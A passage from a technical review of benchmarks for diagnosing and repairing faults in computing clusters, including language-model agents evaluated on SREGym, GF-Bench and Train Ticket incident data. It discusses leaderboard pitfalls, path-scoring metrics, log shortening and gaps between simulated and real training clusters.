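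### What an average ranking leaves out

BARO became less accurate when the telemetry changed. *What a Pooled Leaderboard Does Not Say* (Hu, Liu and Fu, 2026) reran 16 diagnostic methods on three families of benchmarks. BARO's first guess was right 74% of the time on one release of data from Online Boutique, but only 14% of the time on another release from the same application.

The second release contained new incidents and recorded more kinds of metric, including disk activity. BARO now ranked the database's disk activity first in 77 of 90 cases, whatever the fault was, though the true cause was still in its top three 88% of the time. Adding a sensor to a cluster's monitoring could make a diagnostic tool less accurate in the same way, even if the sensor works.

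Hu and colleagues also examined rankings that average over several systems. In 7 of 23 comparisons between published methods, the method that led on average did worse on at least one system or traffic pattern, although only two of those reversals were clearly more than chance. They suggest comparing a method's average lead with the standard deviation of its lead across systems. The lead held on every system in 14 of the 15 comparisons where it was larger than the standard deviation, but reversed somewhere in 6 of the 8 where it was smaller.

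Suppose agent A beats agent B by 30 percentage points on one cluster and by 5 on another, but loses by 5 on a third. Its average lead is 10 points, but the standard deviation is 18, so the average is a poor guide to a fourth cluster. The rule holds partly because of arithmetic, since with only three systems the leading agent can't have lost on any of them if its average lead exceeds about 1.15 standard deviations. The rule summarises the systems already tested well, but it can't guarantee anything about a new one.

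Simple methods did well in this audit too. On the PetShop benchmark, a correlation-based method, one of the basic methods included with the benchmark, found the cause 64% of the time, compared with 45% for the best published method. On the first release of data from Sock Shop, another demonstration application, a simple threshold rule was right 93% of the time, compared with 85% for BARO.

Some scores did not measure the methods. With a newer version of a software library, CausalRCA failed without crashing and returned the metrics in the order they appeared in the input file. The scoring program treated this as a genuine answer. Hu and colleagues caught the problem by comparing the output with the input order. Someone testing an agent on a simulated cluster could shuffle the list of machines and check whether the agent's answer changes, since it should stay the same.

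### Right answers with incomplete explanations

Language-model agents can name the right service without correctly tracing how the failure spread. In *Beyond Fault Localization*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) examined 5,000 agent runs on recorded incidents from Train Ticket. For each of 500 incidents, they worked out which services the fault had affected and how it had spread between them, then compared this path with the one each agent reported.

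Their strictest measure is an F1 score for the links in the path. If $E^*$ is the set of true links and $E$ the set the agent reported, then

$$F_1=\frac{2\,|E\cap E^*|}{|E|+|E^*|}.$$

Suppose a fault in service A spreads to B, then C, then D. An agent reports that A affected B and that B affected D. The agent has named the right cause and three of the four affected services, but only one of the two links it reported is correct, and the true path has three links. Its score is $2/5=0.4$.

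The best agent, ThinkDepth.ai running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, named the right cause in 90% of incidents. Its average link score on those correct answers was 0.67, the highest of the ten combinations of agent and model. With a weaker model, Qwen 3.5 Plus, the same agent named the right cause in only 79% of incidents, but its average link score on correct answers was almost the same, at 0.66.

These scores don't prove that the agents were guessing. Each agent wrote its account of the path at the end of the run, so some links may be missing because the summary was hasty. An incomplete path can also be enough to choose a repair, but it would give an engineer who has to approve that repair a poor explanation of why it should work.

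Lu and colleagues studied 154 wrong diagnoses by ThinkDepth.ai. The agent had taken silence or missing data as a sign of health in 30% of those with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 44% of those with Qwen. This is worrying for training clusters, where silence may be the main symptom, as it was in the hang that Deng and colleagues describe.

An agent can also repair a system without a correct diagnosis. In SREGym, repairs worked in 68–89% of runs with a correct diagnosis and in 22–62% of runs with a wrong one, depending on the agent and noise. Clark and colleagues see the difference as evidence that diagnosis guides repair. That is plausible, but the same pattern would appear if some problems were easier both to diagnose and to repair.

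Scoring on a simulated cluster should check that the faulty machine is no longer in the job, as well as that the job is running. A repair that happens to work may be good enough for a web shop, but if an agent restarts a hung training job and leaves the defective GPU in it, the job may run normally for hours and then hang again. A test that checks the job after ten minutes would count this as a success.

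### Logs from two GPUs

*When Log Parsing Removes What Matters* (Cui, Tian and colleagues, 2026) introduces GF-Bench, the closest of these benchmarks to training-cluster diagnosis. It runs an imitation of a training job on real GPUs, but uses only two. Each GPU does a small calculation and waits briefly, then the two combine their results in a collective operation. The dataset has 100 normal runs, 60 runs in which one GPU runs out of memory, and 60 runs in which one GPU is always late.

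The task is to decide whether a run was normal, using only logs from NCCL, Nvidia's software for communication between GPUs. It doesn't include finding the cause or making a repair. The best method gave GPT-5.4 one example of each kind of run. The table shows its results on 110 other runs, with full logs and with logs shortened by a standard tool.

| | Shortened logs | Full logs |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-memory runs detected | 0 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
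| Slow-GPU runs detected | 30 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| False alarms | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Cost per run | $0.012 | $0.104 |

The tool shortens logs by replacing details that vary, such as machine names, with a placeholder. It also replaced the number that identifies each GPU. In one out-of-memory run, the full log showed that GPU 0 had shut down properly and GPU 1 hadn't. The shortened log used the same placeholder for both GPUs, which hid this difference from the model.

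That clue works only after a job has ended, because a healthy job still running has no shutdown messages either. It is less clear how the model recognised the slow GPUs, since the logs contain no timestamps and Cui and colleagues don't identify the evidence it used. It may have used a real effect of slowness or a simulator artifact. Testing it on slow runs with different settings and lengths would help show which.

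Zero false alarms in 50 runs is also consistent with a true rate as high as 6%. At that rate, a team that checked a healthy job every ten minutes would get more than eight false alarms a day. The researchers present their results as initial evidence for one set-up and plan to add more kinds of fault.

### Accounts from real clusters

Companies that run large training clusters have published accounts of failures that would be hard to reproduce in any of these benchmarks, such as the defective GPU that Deng and colleagues describe. Sensible responses to such failures can also be hard to score. ByteDance's repair system treats a whole group of suspect machines as faulty, and SREGym would mark down an agent that did the same, because most of the machines are healthy.

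These accounts show what real incidents look like, but they are not controlled tests. The success rate that Deng and colleagues report for their tracing tool, for instance, doesn't show how often the tool blamed a healthy GPU or how long engineers would have taken without it. Published case studies may also over-represent incidents that someone eventually solved.

A company could make such a report more useful by listing every incident in a fixed period, including those where the tool gave no answer or the wrong one. It could also count the healthy machines the tool took out of service and the hours engineers spent checking its work. For agents, it should add how often a person stepped in, because an agent that repairs 80% of incidents while an engineer rejects its worst ideas isn't ready to work alone.

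### Where a simulated cluster departs from a real one

The *fault mix* can change a score greatly. The new kinds of failure make up 13 of SREGym's 90 problems, and Claude Code succeeded in 61% of runs without noise. If the new kinds made up half the problems, and success rates on the new and other kinds stayed the same, Claude Code's score would fall to 47% and Codex's would fall from 53% to 38%. SRE-Marathon's mix comes from online services, so a cluster team can't assume that it suits training jobs.

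*Gray failures*, in which a part works badly but looks healthy to the monitoring system, are easy to leave out by accident. Tian and colleagues accept a code or configuration fault into their catalogue only if it quickly causes a restart or enough errors to notice. This is a sensible way to confirm that a fault takes effect, but it excludes quiet ones. For example, a five-minute check would exclude a fault that makes a GPU fail after six hours.

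*Scale* affects both how hard a fault is to find and how an agent has to look for it. With two GPUs, an agent that guesses which one is faulty will be right half the time, but with 1,024 it will almost always be wrong. The full logs for one short GF-Bench run, with a brief prompt, came to about 13,800 tokens (the pieces of text a model reads). At the same rate per GPU, a run on 1,024 GPUs would need about 7 million tokens, so an agent would have to choose what to read.

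*Timing* is often artificial. SRE-Marathon's faults end on a schedule, and its clock pauses while the benchmark sets up the next fault. On a training cluster, a fault can last until somebody fixes it, and a restart can take longer than an entire GF-Bench run. Testers should let slow repairs finish and count the time they take against the agent.

Missing telemetry needs separate tests because agents can mistake a lack of data for a sign that a machine is healthy. A tester could inject the same fault twice, first with all the metrics present and then with the most useful one missing. The agent should be less certain the second time, but it shouldn't conclude that the machine is fine.

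The last difference is *people*, who both cause incidents and help with repairs. Code and configuration bugs caused 39.5% of the serious incidents in the study that Tian and colleagues used, and people introduce many such bugs. An engineer can ask a colleague what changed that morning, but the tools in SREGym and SRE-Marathon don't let the agent ask anyone. A language model could play the colleague in a simulated cluster, but the task would be too easy if the model always answered immediately and remembered every change. The tester would therefore have to compare the simulated colleague with real ones.

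### No paired test of cluster agents

None of the benchmarks or company accounts described here tests the same repair agents on matched simulated and real training clusters. Their results therefore can't be used to calculate an SRCC for ranking such agents or a $\rho$ for estimating how much real testing a simulator could save.

SRE-Marathon includes one run that looks like a step in this direction. ReAct scored 17.0 on a cluster of seven virtual machines, compared with 20.1 and 7.3 in two runs on a single virtual machine. But each run used a different random sequence of faults, and the two single-machine scores show how much the sequence alone can affect the result. Tian and colleagues could use the same sequence on both clusters, since their software can reproduce it exactly. Both clusters would still run a demonstration shop on virtual machines, so the comparison would measure the effect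 of a larger cluster, not the gap between simulated and real training failures.
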